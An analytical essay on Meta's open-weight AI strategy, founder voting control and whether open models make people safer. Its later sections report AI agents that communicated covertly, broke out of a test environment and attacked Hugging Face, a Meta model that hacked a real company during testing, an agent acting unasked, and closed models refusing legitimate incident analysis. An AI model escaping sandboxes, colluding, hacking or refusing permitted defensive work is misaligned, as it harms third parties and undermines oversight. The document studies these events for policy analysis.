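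Zuckerberg fears a system that no other system can check, and this fear fits the first row best. A lab that used a powerful model only for its own research could get far ahead without anyone else knowing how strong the model was. Meta, by contrast, lets rival companies buy access to Wonder, so they can measure what it can do and use it to find holes in their own software. On this reading, Meta's approach is consistent with Zuckerberg's concern.

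But the same reading also applies to most of Meta's competitors, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to very capable models too. Zuckerberg can't fairly say they keep their closed models "for themselves" while calling his own widely distributed. He could still criticise Anthropic for limiting Mythos to partners, or any lab for models it hasn't announced. A lab may also have used a model privately for months before selling access to it.

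Paid access is also a poor check on the company that sells it. If a newspaper used an agent built on Wonder to investigate Meta, Meta could close its account. If the newspaper ran Muse Spark Open on its own machines instead, Meta couldn't cut it off, but the newspaper would have a weaker model than Meta's lawyers have. It would probably do better to buy access from Anthropic or Google. Competition between closed labs would then protect the newspaper, and Meta's open weights would contribute little.

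### OpenAI's gpt-oss and xAI's older Groks

OpenAI is another American lab that has published open-weight models weaker than its best. On 5 August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI said the larger one came close to o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models, on reasoning tests. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a much stronger model, without releasing the weights.

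Altman had postponed gpt-oss that July for more safety tests, saying that the weights couldn't be pulled back once they were out. OpenAI then tried to make the larger model dangerous by fine-tuning it for biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below the company's own threshold for high-risk ability. That is good evidence that a lab can take safety seriously and still release a model's weights, although the test was easier to pass because gpt-oss wasn't OpenAI's best model.

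Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, has released the weights of old products instead of building separate models to give away. It released Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Musk described Grok 2.5 as the company's best model of the previous year, but xAI was already selling Grok 4 when it released the weights. Musk said the weights of Grok 3 would follow in about six months.

| Developer | What it published | What it was selling by that week | How it chose the open model |
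|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | gpt-oss | GPT-5 | Built it for open release |
| xAI, August 2025 | Grok 2.5 | Grok 4 | Took an older product |
| Meta, October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder | Took an older product and added safety training |

Meta was quicker than xAI, and its open model was much closer to the frontier of its day than Grok 2.5 was. But none of the three companies has committed to a release schedule. A commitment to publish every model, say, six months after launch would be more useful to a hospital or a startup than another statement of support for open source, because they could plan around it. A lab could still make an exception for a model that failed its safety tests, if it said so and published the results.

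## Founders' voting control of the companies that make the argument

Meta's release schedule depends on Zuckerberg, who could cancel it. He owns less than a seventh of the company but has about three fifths of the votes. He also decided to open Meta's models to businesses for the first time, with Llama 2. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, recalled that Zuckerberg ended the discussion by saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it" (Fortune, 2024).

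### How 14 percent of the company becomes 61 percent of the votes

Meta has two classes of stock with unequal votes. A Class A share, which anyone can buy on the stock exchange, carries one vote, and a Class B share carries ten. Zuckerberg holds nearly all the Class B shares, according to Michael Frerichs, the Illinois treasurer, who oversees a college savings fund that owns Meta stock (Frerichs (2026), in *Notice of Exempt Solicitation*).

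Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, gives the size of the holdings. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed after the meeting, reports that about 5.18 billion votes were present, or 92.19 percent of all votes, so the total is about 5.62 billion.

| Holder | Shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, Class B | 341.8 million | 3,418 million |
| Zuckerberg, Class A | 0.6 million | 0.6 million |
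| Everyone else | About 2,197 million | About 2,201 million |
| Total | About 2,539 million | About 5,620 million |

Zuckerberg has 342.5 million of Meta's 2,539 million shares, or 13.5 percent, and 3,419 million of its 5,620 million votes, or 60.8 percent. Shareholders who want to change the voting system usually round these figures to 14 and 61 percent.

More generally, if a founder owns a fraction *e* of a company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one-vote shares, the founder has 10*e*/(1 + 9*e*) of the votes. That is a majority when *e* is greater than 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. Class B shares normally convert to Class A shares when Zuckerberg sells them. He could sell about 110 million Class B shares, nearly a third of his stake, and still outvote all the other shareholders combined.

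### The vote of May 2026

On 27 May 2026, Meta's shareholders voted on a proposal from NorthStar Asset Management, an investment firm, to give every share one vote. It asked the board to phase out the extra votes that some shares carry, within seven years or on another timetable the board could justify. The proposal got 26.5 percent of the vote, with about 1,313 million votes in favour and 3,648 million against. It could not have passed without Zuckerberg's support, since all the other shareholders together have only 39 percent of the votes.

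Meta doesn't publish separate results for each class of shares, but anyone can estimate what the other shareholders wanted by assuming that Zuckerberg voted against. That is a safe assumption here, because he has far more votes than the proposal received. Taking his 3,419 million votes away from the 3,648 million against leaves about 229 million:

1,313 / (1,313 + 229) ≈ 85 percent

The newsletter corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, did the same calculation for every item on the ballot. The table gives five of its results.

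| Proposal | Support in the official count | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| A yearly vote on executives' pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Separate results for each class of shares | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| A report on how Meta oversees its use of data for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| A data protection assessment of Meta's AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |

Some shareholders didn't vote, and they may have been happier with the structure than those who did. But even if all of them had voted against the change, about 60 percent of the votes not held by Zuckerberg would still have been in favour.

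NorthStar wrote in its proposal that 88 percent of outside shareholders had supported one vote per share in 2025, but didn't explain how it got that number. Frerichs's office estimated 82.4 percent for what seems to be the same proposal, after removing Zuckerberg's Class B votes. For 2024, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* puts support at 84 percent, and Frerichs's office puts it at 83.8 percent. The 2026 result is close to those of earlier years, and the apparent fall from 88 to 85 percent may come only from a difference in method.

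The last two rows of the table matter more for AI. Most of the other shareholders wanted more power over Meta, but they didn't want the company to report more on its AI. Equal votes would have made Zuckerberg answer to investors, who may care more about revenue than about who controls AI. They might well have wanted Meta to sell Llama rather than give it away.

### The board's defence

Meta's directors recommended voting against the proposal. They argued that the structure lets the company focus on the long term, and that various studies have found that unequal voting rights don't hinder companies' performance. They added that every director except Zuckerberg is independent under stock exchange rules, that these directors meet without management, and that a lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, counterbalances Zuckerberg.

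The long-term argument has some force, and open weights are a fairly good example of it. Llama cost a great deal and brought in little direct revenue, so a chief executive who feared losing his job over a bad quarter might not have published it. NorthStar itself points out that Meta's shares lost $214 billion in value in October 2025 after its spending on AI alarmed investors. Zuckerberg could keep spending anyway, but the same freedom let him keep Muse Spark closed in April 2026 without persuading anyone outside the company.

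The directors' other argument, about independence, is weaker. Under the rules, a director with no job at Meta and no close business ties to it counts as independent, even if he or she owes the seat to the founder's votes.

### The promise of board oversight

In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that it wasn't in his own, Meta's or the world's interest for anyone to be the "sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed". He said Meta was therefore "implementing" a structure in which its independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He encouraged other labs to do something similar, because their chief executives also have wide authority over releases.

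It is unclear how much of this Meta has put into effect. The company doesn't seem to have published a board resolution, a committee charter or the criteria. It said in October that Muse Spark Open had passed the tests in its scaling framework, which might be the criteria Zuckerberg meant. But there is no public sign that the directors approved the framework for this purpose, or that they reviewed the release before anyone could download the weights.

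The wording also leaves open what happens if the directors find that a model falls short. They might be able to block it, or they might only be able to say so. Here is what the promise would cover if the directors could block a release:

| Decision | Would the promised review cover it? |
|---|---|
| Publishing the weights of a model the directors think unsafe | Yes, they could forbid it |
| Selling access to such a model | Yes, if "release" includes closed models |
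| Keeping the weights of a safe model private | No |
| Using a powerful model only inside Meta | Probably not, since Meta wouldn't be releasing it |

The directors could therefore make Meta less open but not more open. That is reasonable for a safety rule, since it would be odd to call a model unsafe because too few people have it. But the rule does little for the balance of power, because a review of releases would probably miss the labs Zuckerberg fears most, which keep powerful models for themselves.

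Meta's directors already have more legal power than the essay would give them. Meta is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. The board could order Meta to publish the weights of Muse Wonder, or forbid it to publish any more models. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he could then replace the directors.

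### Who elects and removes the directors

Meta's shareholders elect all the directors every year, so Zuckerberg can elect all of them by himself. He also doesn't have to wait for the next meeting to remove one, because holders of a majority of the votes in a Delaware company with yearly elections can generally do so at any time, without giving a reason.

In the May results, John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, kept his seat on Meta's board with 82.7 percent of the votes. He had attended fewer than three quarters of the board's meetings, which Meta attributed to unavoidable conflicts. Without Zuckerberg's votes he would have had 44.6 percent, according to corpgov. Zuckerberg's votes kept Elkann on the board, and they could also remove a director whom all the other shareholders wanted to keep.

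Boyden's *Meta Sees Red Agenda* reports that Hillary Sale, who teaches corporate governance at Georgetown University, and others have contended that Zuckerberg's voting control makes him immune to input from his board. That is probably an overstatement. A director who resigned in protest over an unsafe release would do Meta real damage, especially after Zuckerberg had promised to listen. Directors also have legal duties to the company. Shareholders accused Meta's directors of failing to oversee Zuckerberg on privacy, and the case settled for $190 million in November 2025. But a lawsuit comes after the fact, when the model's weights may already be public.

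Formal independence may not be enough, as the case of Marc Andreessen shows. He is a venture capitalist who has been on the board since 2008. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, signed the industry letter of July 2026 in favour of open weights and has invested in developers of open models, including Mistral. He would nevertheless be among the directors judging whether a release was safe. He might be a useful advocate for openness on the board, but his views make him a less convincing judge of the dangers of openness.

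Andreessen was in a similar position in 2016, when the company, then called Facebook, planned to create non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his wealth and keep control. Andreessen sat on the small committee that negotiated with Zuckerberg on behalf of the other shareholders. When some of those shareholders sued, court papers revealed that he had texted Zuckerberg advice during the talks. The committee had not stopped the plan, but the company dropped it in September 2017, shortly before the lawsuit was due to go to trial.

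Meta has also shown that it can write firmer rules when it has to. After a 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, it set up a board committee on privacy. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* stopped the board from removing a member of that committee unless a second committee recommended it. An equivalent for AI could protect directors who vote against a release. It would have to protect them from the founder's votes as well as from their colleagues, and someone outside Meta would have to be able to enforce it. Meta made its August promise to the public and can change it.

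Zuckerberg is right that the heads of other labs also have great authority over releases, but unlike him, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic do not have the final vote. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days only because employees and investors demanded it. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the directors. These arrangements may fail under pressure, as OpenAI's did.

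### Palantir, SpaceX and DeepSeek

Several other people who argue for open weights also control their companies, though by different means. The table also includes Nvidia, whose founder doesn't control the company. The figures are approximate.

| Company | Founder | Share of the company | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 13.5% | 60.8% |
| Palantir | Karp, Peter Thiel and Stephen Cohen together | Can fall to about 4% without loss of control | Just under half, and sometimes more |
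| SpaceX, before it took over xAI in February 2026 | Musk | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek, early 2025 | Liang | 84% | A clear majority |
| Nvidia | Huang | Under 4% | Under 4% |

Palantir's voting system is the most unusual. Its three founders hold Class F shares, which carry a variable number of votes. As long as the founders together keep 100 million shares, these votes can adjust to bring them to 49.999999 percent of the total, and some of their other shares may take them past half. Meta's founder would lose his majority if he sold too many shares, but Palantir's founders could sell most of theirs and keep nearly the same voting power.

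Palantir mainly uses other developers' models, so its founders have little influence over the supply of open weights. They have much more influence over what happens to a hospital or an army that has built its work around Palantir's software.

Musk has influence over that supply. The merger with xAI probably did not weaken his control, since he controlled both companies. When he said that xAI would publish the weights of Grok 3, no other shareholder had enough votes to make him do so.

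Liang needs no special shares because he owned most of DeepSeek outright. Investors who have bought in since early 2025 would have reduced his stake, but it was large enough for him to sell much of it and keep control. DeepSeek's permissive licences seem to stem largely from his belief in publishing. His belief and his control greatly help people who use open models, but their supply depends on him keeping that belief and on the Chinese government letting him act on it.

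The criticism of founders' voting control doesn't apply to Huang, who also defends open weights. Nvidia has one class of shares, and its other shareholders could vote him out. This doesn't make his argument stronger, but critics can't rebut it by pointing to his voting control.

### The charge of hypocrisy

After the August essay, Will Oremus wrote in The Atlantic that Zuckerberg had emerged as a critic of corporate power even though he "single-handedly commands a $1.5 trillion tech giant", according to The Week's *Meta*. Oremus also thought Zuckerberg was trying to present Meta as the little guy. The figures above support Oremus's criticism, since few people control a company of that size so completely.

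Other critics doubt Zuckerberg's sincerity for different reasons. Casey Newton of Platformer notes that most of the policies Zuckerberg recommends would help Meta, and that he celebrates democracy while Meta makes secretive deals to build data centres. In a Bloomberg column, *Don't buy Zuckerberg's 'good guy of AI' act*, Lee (2026) argues that Meta lacked an all-powerful closed model only because it had failed to build a competitive one. Two months later Meta had a competitive model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed, which gives Lee's argument some support.

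Even if all this is true, it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. If a king wrote an essay against monarchy, people would have reason to doubt that he meant it, but the essay would be as good or bad as if someone else had written it. Zuckerberg's share of the votes has no bearing on whether a single superintelligence could be fair to people who want opposite things, or whether a hospital is safer with its own copy of a model.

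Critics of Meta have reached the same conclusion about open weights, which further weakens the charge as a refutation. Fight for the Future (2026) says it has worked to destroy Meta's business model and almost never agrees with Zuckerberg. Yet on the day of his essay, it called open source AI vital for preventing a future in which oligarchs, evidently including Zuckerberg, control everything.

Oremus's observation follows from Zuckerberg's own argument, which makes it more damaging than an ordinary objection. If Meta succeeds in building superintelligence, Zuckerberg will be one of the few individuals he warns about, so anyone who accepts his argument has reason to want limits on his control of Meta. He partly accepts this, saying he shouldn't be the only person who decides. But eleven weeks before he published the essay, he voted down the only ballot proposal that would have ended his voting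 majority.

One could defend Zuckerberg's voting control. The results on AI suggest that Meta's other shareholders might have used their power to close its models and charge more for them. Replacing one owner with thousands of investors also wouldn't give a say to the billions of people who use Meta's services, or to those who never will. But his control conflicts with his own theory that competing interests check one another, because he has made sure that nobody inside Meta can check him.

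### What a founder can stop and what he can't

Founder control does weaken the argument in another way, because the argument depends on new releases, and at Meta, SpaceX and DeepSeek one person can end them. This would be a problem even if all three founders were sincere. A sincere founder can still lose interest, run short of money, die, or decide, perhaps rightly, that the next model is too dangerous to release.

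A company without a controlling founder can also stop giving models away, and Amazon's shareholders are unlikely to insist that it continue. But a controlling founder can change course faster and with less explanation, which makes it harder for others to plan. A university that chose Llama in 2024 would have had to guess what Zuckerberg would want in 2026. It could have inferred more about an ordinary company's intentions from that company's need for revenue.

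Defenders of open weights can fairly reply that no founder can undo a release. Even if Zuckerberg owned every share in Meta, he couldn't delete Muse Spark Open from a clinic's computers. So the more control one person has over a company, the more its published weights matter compared with its promises.

That reply doesn't cover the next model or the personal agents that Meta would run on its own machines. If Zuckerberg decided to end the agents' private mode, the other shareholders couldn't outvote him. Founder control therefore matters much more to Meta's 2026 plan than it did to its 2024 plan, when the company was releasing model files for others to run.

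A founder who wanted people to rely on future releases could give up some of his power to withhold them. Software companies sometimes leave their source code with an outside agent, who must give it to customers if the company goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Meta could similarly leave the weights of each new model with a trustee, under a contract to publish them after a year unless the model had failed an agreed safety test. Zuckerberg could refuse to deposit the next model, but a well-written contract would stop him from taking back those already deposited.

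## Whether wide access to powerful models makes people safer

A contract to publish every model after a year would make releases more dependable, but that is desirable only if wide access to powerful AI makes people safer. Zuckerberg and the signatories of the July letter think it does. They are right only if defenders gain at least as much from a release as attackers do, and gain it soon enough. If a criminal needs one week to turn a new model into a working attack and a hospital needs eight weeks to protect itself, the hospital is exposed for seven weeks, even if it ends up safer than before. Defenders might meet both conditions for hacking but not for biological weapons, so each kind of harm needs to be checked separately.

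### Marginal risk

Attackers had search engines, textbooks and hacking tools before anyone published a model's weights. What matters in deciding on a release is therefore the harm it adds beyond what existing tools allow, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call marginal risk. The 25 authors, who included people at Meta and Hugging Face as well as academics, proposed six steps for assessing it:

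1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary analysis, open models added little risk when attackers used them to search for software flaws, but a lot when people used them to make sexual images of someone without consent. People could adapt an open image model to depict a particular woman and run it on a phone, and owning the same model would not protect her.

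A release's effect on safety depends on what one compares it with. When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, stronger Chinese open-weight models were already available, so it probably gave neither attackers nor defenders much that was new. Small increases in risk can also compound. If ten releases each raise a risk by 5 percent, together they raise it by 63 percent.

The US government used the same idea in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). After a consultation that drew 332 comments, the agency concluded that the evidence was too thin to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now and monitor the risks, partly by measuring how long open models take to match closed ones. NTIA also recognized that, if the government waited, evidence for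 a restriction might appear only after somebody had released the dangerous model.

### How well open models can hack

Government testers now have much better evidence about how well AI models can hack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's centre for testing AI, found that Zhipu's open-weight model was about as good at hacking in June 2026 as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had been in February. CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute then jointly tested Moonshot's K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights, and reported the results in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

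In one test, a model got initial access to a simulated company network and had to complete a long series of steps, ending with stealing data. In another, it had to produce full exploits, which are attacks that let it run any code on the target. The table combines the results that TechInformed and The Decoder report.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
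| Full exploits, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the first row probably understates the gap. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

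A private test by Irregular had similar results. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 kept track of an attack across several systems and recovered from setbacks, which GLM-5.2 had rarely done. K3 had no verified successes on a harder set of tasks.

In July, defenders could rent models that were much better at hacking than anything an attacker could download. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep such an advantage in access when they judged the marginal risk to be low. But a dentist's office or a village school probably has the kind of weakly defended system that K3 could attack, and probably employs no one who could use a better model to protect it. The advantage has also shrunk since July, because Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can build more sophisticated attacks.

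### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best real example of open weights helping a defender comes from Hugging Face, which AI agents attacked in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then collected credentials and spread to several groups of computers over a weekend. The company's AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion.

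Hugging Face staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the logs to closed models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, running it on the company's own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company.

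Zuckerberg cites the incident in Meta's August essay, writing that companies such as Hugging Face had relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". That goes a little further than the disclosure, in which Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with analysing the attack but lists its repairs separately, without saying that a model made them. Hugging Face also says the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

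Even so, the incident supports Zuckerberg on an important point. Hugging Face could pay for better models than GLM-5.2, so it appeared to have the advantage that Kapoor and colleagues assumed. But the better models refused the work, so GLM-5.2, a weaker model that nobody could forbid Hugging Face to use, was more useful.

This incident may make open weights look better than they will in most attacks, because here they helped only the defender. The attackers were closed OpenAI models, chiefly a research model that OpenAI had never released. Another attacker might download GLM-5.2 too. Hugging Face also has its own hardware and employs people who run large models every day. It advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but most small organisations would have to pay a specialist to set that up.

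### Finding flaws and fixing them

An attacker can use a flaw almost as soon as AI finds it, but a defender's discovery protects nobody until someone has written a fix and the people affected have installed it. Somebody must confirm each of the more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that defenders found with Mythos, fix the code and check that the fix breaks nothing else. If a project receives reports of 100 AI-discovered flaws a week and its volunteers can fix 20, the backlog grows by 80 a week, and an attacker with a similar model could find any of the unfixed flaws.

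Installing fixes can take even longer. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows that an American intelligence agency had been exploiting. A month later, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack tool. Four weeks after that, hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England even though the fix had been available for 59 days.

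Open weights can help people find flaws and write fixes faster, but they don't help a hospital that can't switch off a scanner to update it. Defenders therefore need a head start, and the two weeks Zhipu gave them with GLM-5.3 look much too short, given that 59 days weren't enough in 2017.

Zuckerberg says that in the long term, superintelligence will make most of the world's code "verifiably secure", which presumably means proving mathematically that a program can't misbehave in certain ways. That would remove many flaws before anyone could exploit them. It would help less with stolen credentials, which the agents used to move through Hugging Face, or with old machines whose software nobody replaces.

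### What happened when a Meta model hacked a company

Five days before Zuckerberg published his essay, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that Meta blamed an error by its testing partner, Irregular, that gave the model unintended internet access. Irregular also tested Kimi K3.

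Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Zuckerberg about the incident in a letter two days later. In it, she identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and describes the test as a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a practice target (Blunt Rochester, 2026). According to the AI Incident Database, Meta hadn't publicly confirmed which model it was. One person told Mann that the model had also changed the company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*).

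Irregular, a third-party tester, had in effect left internet access open while testing models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular denied that any model had escaped from a sealed environment. The labs had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. In one scenario, the name of an invented target happened to match a real website.

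On this evidence, the Meta incident was an accident in which people asked a closed model to hack something, removed its safeguards and left it online. Blunt Rochester's phrase "malicious behavior" therefore seems too strong. But "misconfiguration" makes the incident sound too harmless, since the model broke into a real company that nobody had meant it to attack. The model wasn't even especially good at hacking. In Irregular's *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it completed only one multi-stage challenge and often lost track of what it was doing.

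Such accidents seem to be rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet and found three break-ins, or about one in 47,000. In a follow-up, it reported a fourth among runs that its first search had missed. Meta promised a "full retrospective" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*) but doesn't seem to have published one. Blunt Rochester asked for the model's exact instructions, which would help to show how far it strayed from its task.

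Muse Spark 1.1 was a closed model used by professionals, so the incident isn't evidence that publishing weights causes harm. But it gives some reason to worry about many people running capable models without safeguards, since most of them will have less experience than Irregular and nobody will review their logs.

### Biology, where defence may take years

Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree about how easily someone planning a biological attack could get the physical materials. Zuckerberg expects governments to find it easier to control physical components than the spread of knowledge. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with "widely available materials". If he is right about the materials, controls on physical components would stop few attacks. One such control, having companies that make DNA to order refuse suspicious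 customers, works only if nearly all of them do it.

Zuckerberg also points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because there is no money in it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a partial counterexample, because it wanted mass death rather than profit. Its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s failed, but it killed people on the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The cult had money and trained scientists, so its biological failures suggest that a lack of practical skill was a large part of the obstacle. If a model could supply that skill, the rarity of past attacks would be a poor guide to future risk.

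Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies, both from 2024, in which language models gave people little more help towards a biological attack than the internet did. Even the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI fine-tuned for biology fell far short of human experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. Other open-weight models already came close to that version on some tests, so releasing gpt-oss added little risk.

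More recent models give more cause for concern. Meta judged that without safeguards, the first Muse Spark, a closed model, had probably reached the company's "high risk" category in chemistry and biology. Meta then added several layers of protection and offered the model as a service. Meta says the more capable Muse Spark Open met the company's thresholds for release.

Once the weights are public, though, the model's capabilities without its safeguards matter most. Meta didn't report those in its announcement. It may have removed dangerous knowledge during training, or tested a version without safeguards and found it acceptable. If it did neither, the thresholds are much less reassuring than they sound.

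Amodei has the stronger case on the speed of defence. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine in January 2020, within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all of that time, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. A hospital with a superintelligent AI biologist could save a few days on the design, but it would still have to wait for the vaccine to be tested and manufactured.

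Zuckerberg's proposal to speed up approvals would shorten part of the wait for a vaccine. Masks, better ventilation and stocks of general antiviral drugs could also help before one arrived. These are all ways to prepare for an attack, but none requires the public to have the model's weights, so they are not a reason to publish the weights.

### Whether AI agents would check one another

Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover out of their analysis, calling the scenarios speculative. Zuckerberg takes the danger more seriously and expects rival agents to keep one another in check. The Hugging Face break-in offers some evidence both for and against this view.

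According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents unexpectedly began to communicate in May through an internal store of software packages. In early July they broke into the store and caused an outage. They then used another, previously unknown flaw in it to get out of their test environment. Osmonbekov reports that they had used a message board to help one another with tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies when their tasks were hard.

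These agents all belonged to one company and were working on the same kind of test, so they had little reason to compete. Their cooperation shows that having many agents isn't enough to make them keep one another in check, but it doesn't show what agents with rival owners would do.

Hugging Face's response comes closer to what Zuckerberg has in mind. Its monitoring system caught an American company's agents, and Hugging Face then used a Chinese model to work out what they had done. But people had set up the monitoring and directed the analysis, and the alarm came after the agents had taken credentials. That was soon enough to limit the break-in, but it would have been too late if the agents had done something that nobody could undo.

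Agents with different owners might also fail together because their models are related. Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to make shared faults less common, because people can customise their copies. But distillation, which Zuckerberg defends, may pass on a model's blind spots along with its skills. A billion agents built on five closely related models would provide far fewer than a billion independent checks.

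Zuckerberg expects agents to be trustworthy by the time billions of people rely on them. In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described actions that Meta's own agent, Muse, had taken without being asked. Employees also worried that it was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. Meta can probably fix these ordinary faults, but an agent that mixes up users' conversations isn't yet ready to protect those users from each other.

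Chan and Ortutay report that Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, pointed to the summer's hacks and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Companies that keep their weights private would find his question just as hard to answer. Aguirre wants governments to pause the development of advanced AI, so he wouldn't regard closed weights as a solution either.

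### Where risk spreads but power does not

The two main criticisms of open weights combine into a harsher one, that publishing a model spreads risk to everyone without changing who holds power. This fairly describes the effect of open image models on people whose faces appear in fake sexual images. The models exposed them to a new risk and gave them nothing they could use against it.

Whether wide access to powerful models makes people safer from hacking depends on who is defending. Open weights give real power to an organisation with security staff. Hugging Face could investigate an attack because it used an open-weight model, which no company could refuse it. By contrast, a village school mostly faces new attackers, unless a government or a software supplier uses the same models on its behalf and gets the fixes installed.

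If Amodei is right, the harsher criticism would fit biology well. Someone with a downloaded model might be able to start an epidemic, while the power to stop one would stay with governments and drug companies. But there is little public evidence on whether any published model gives a person that ability. The British and American institutes tested K3 only for hacking, and developers' own assessments are hard for outsiders to check. A useful test would measure how much an open-weight model with its safeguards removed helps untrained people do harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty.

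For loss of control, there is too little evidence to support either side. A good test would be to give agents from different developers conflicting goals and count how often they report another agent's misconduct, ignore it or join in.
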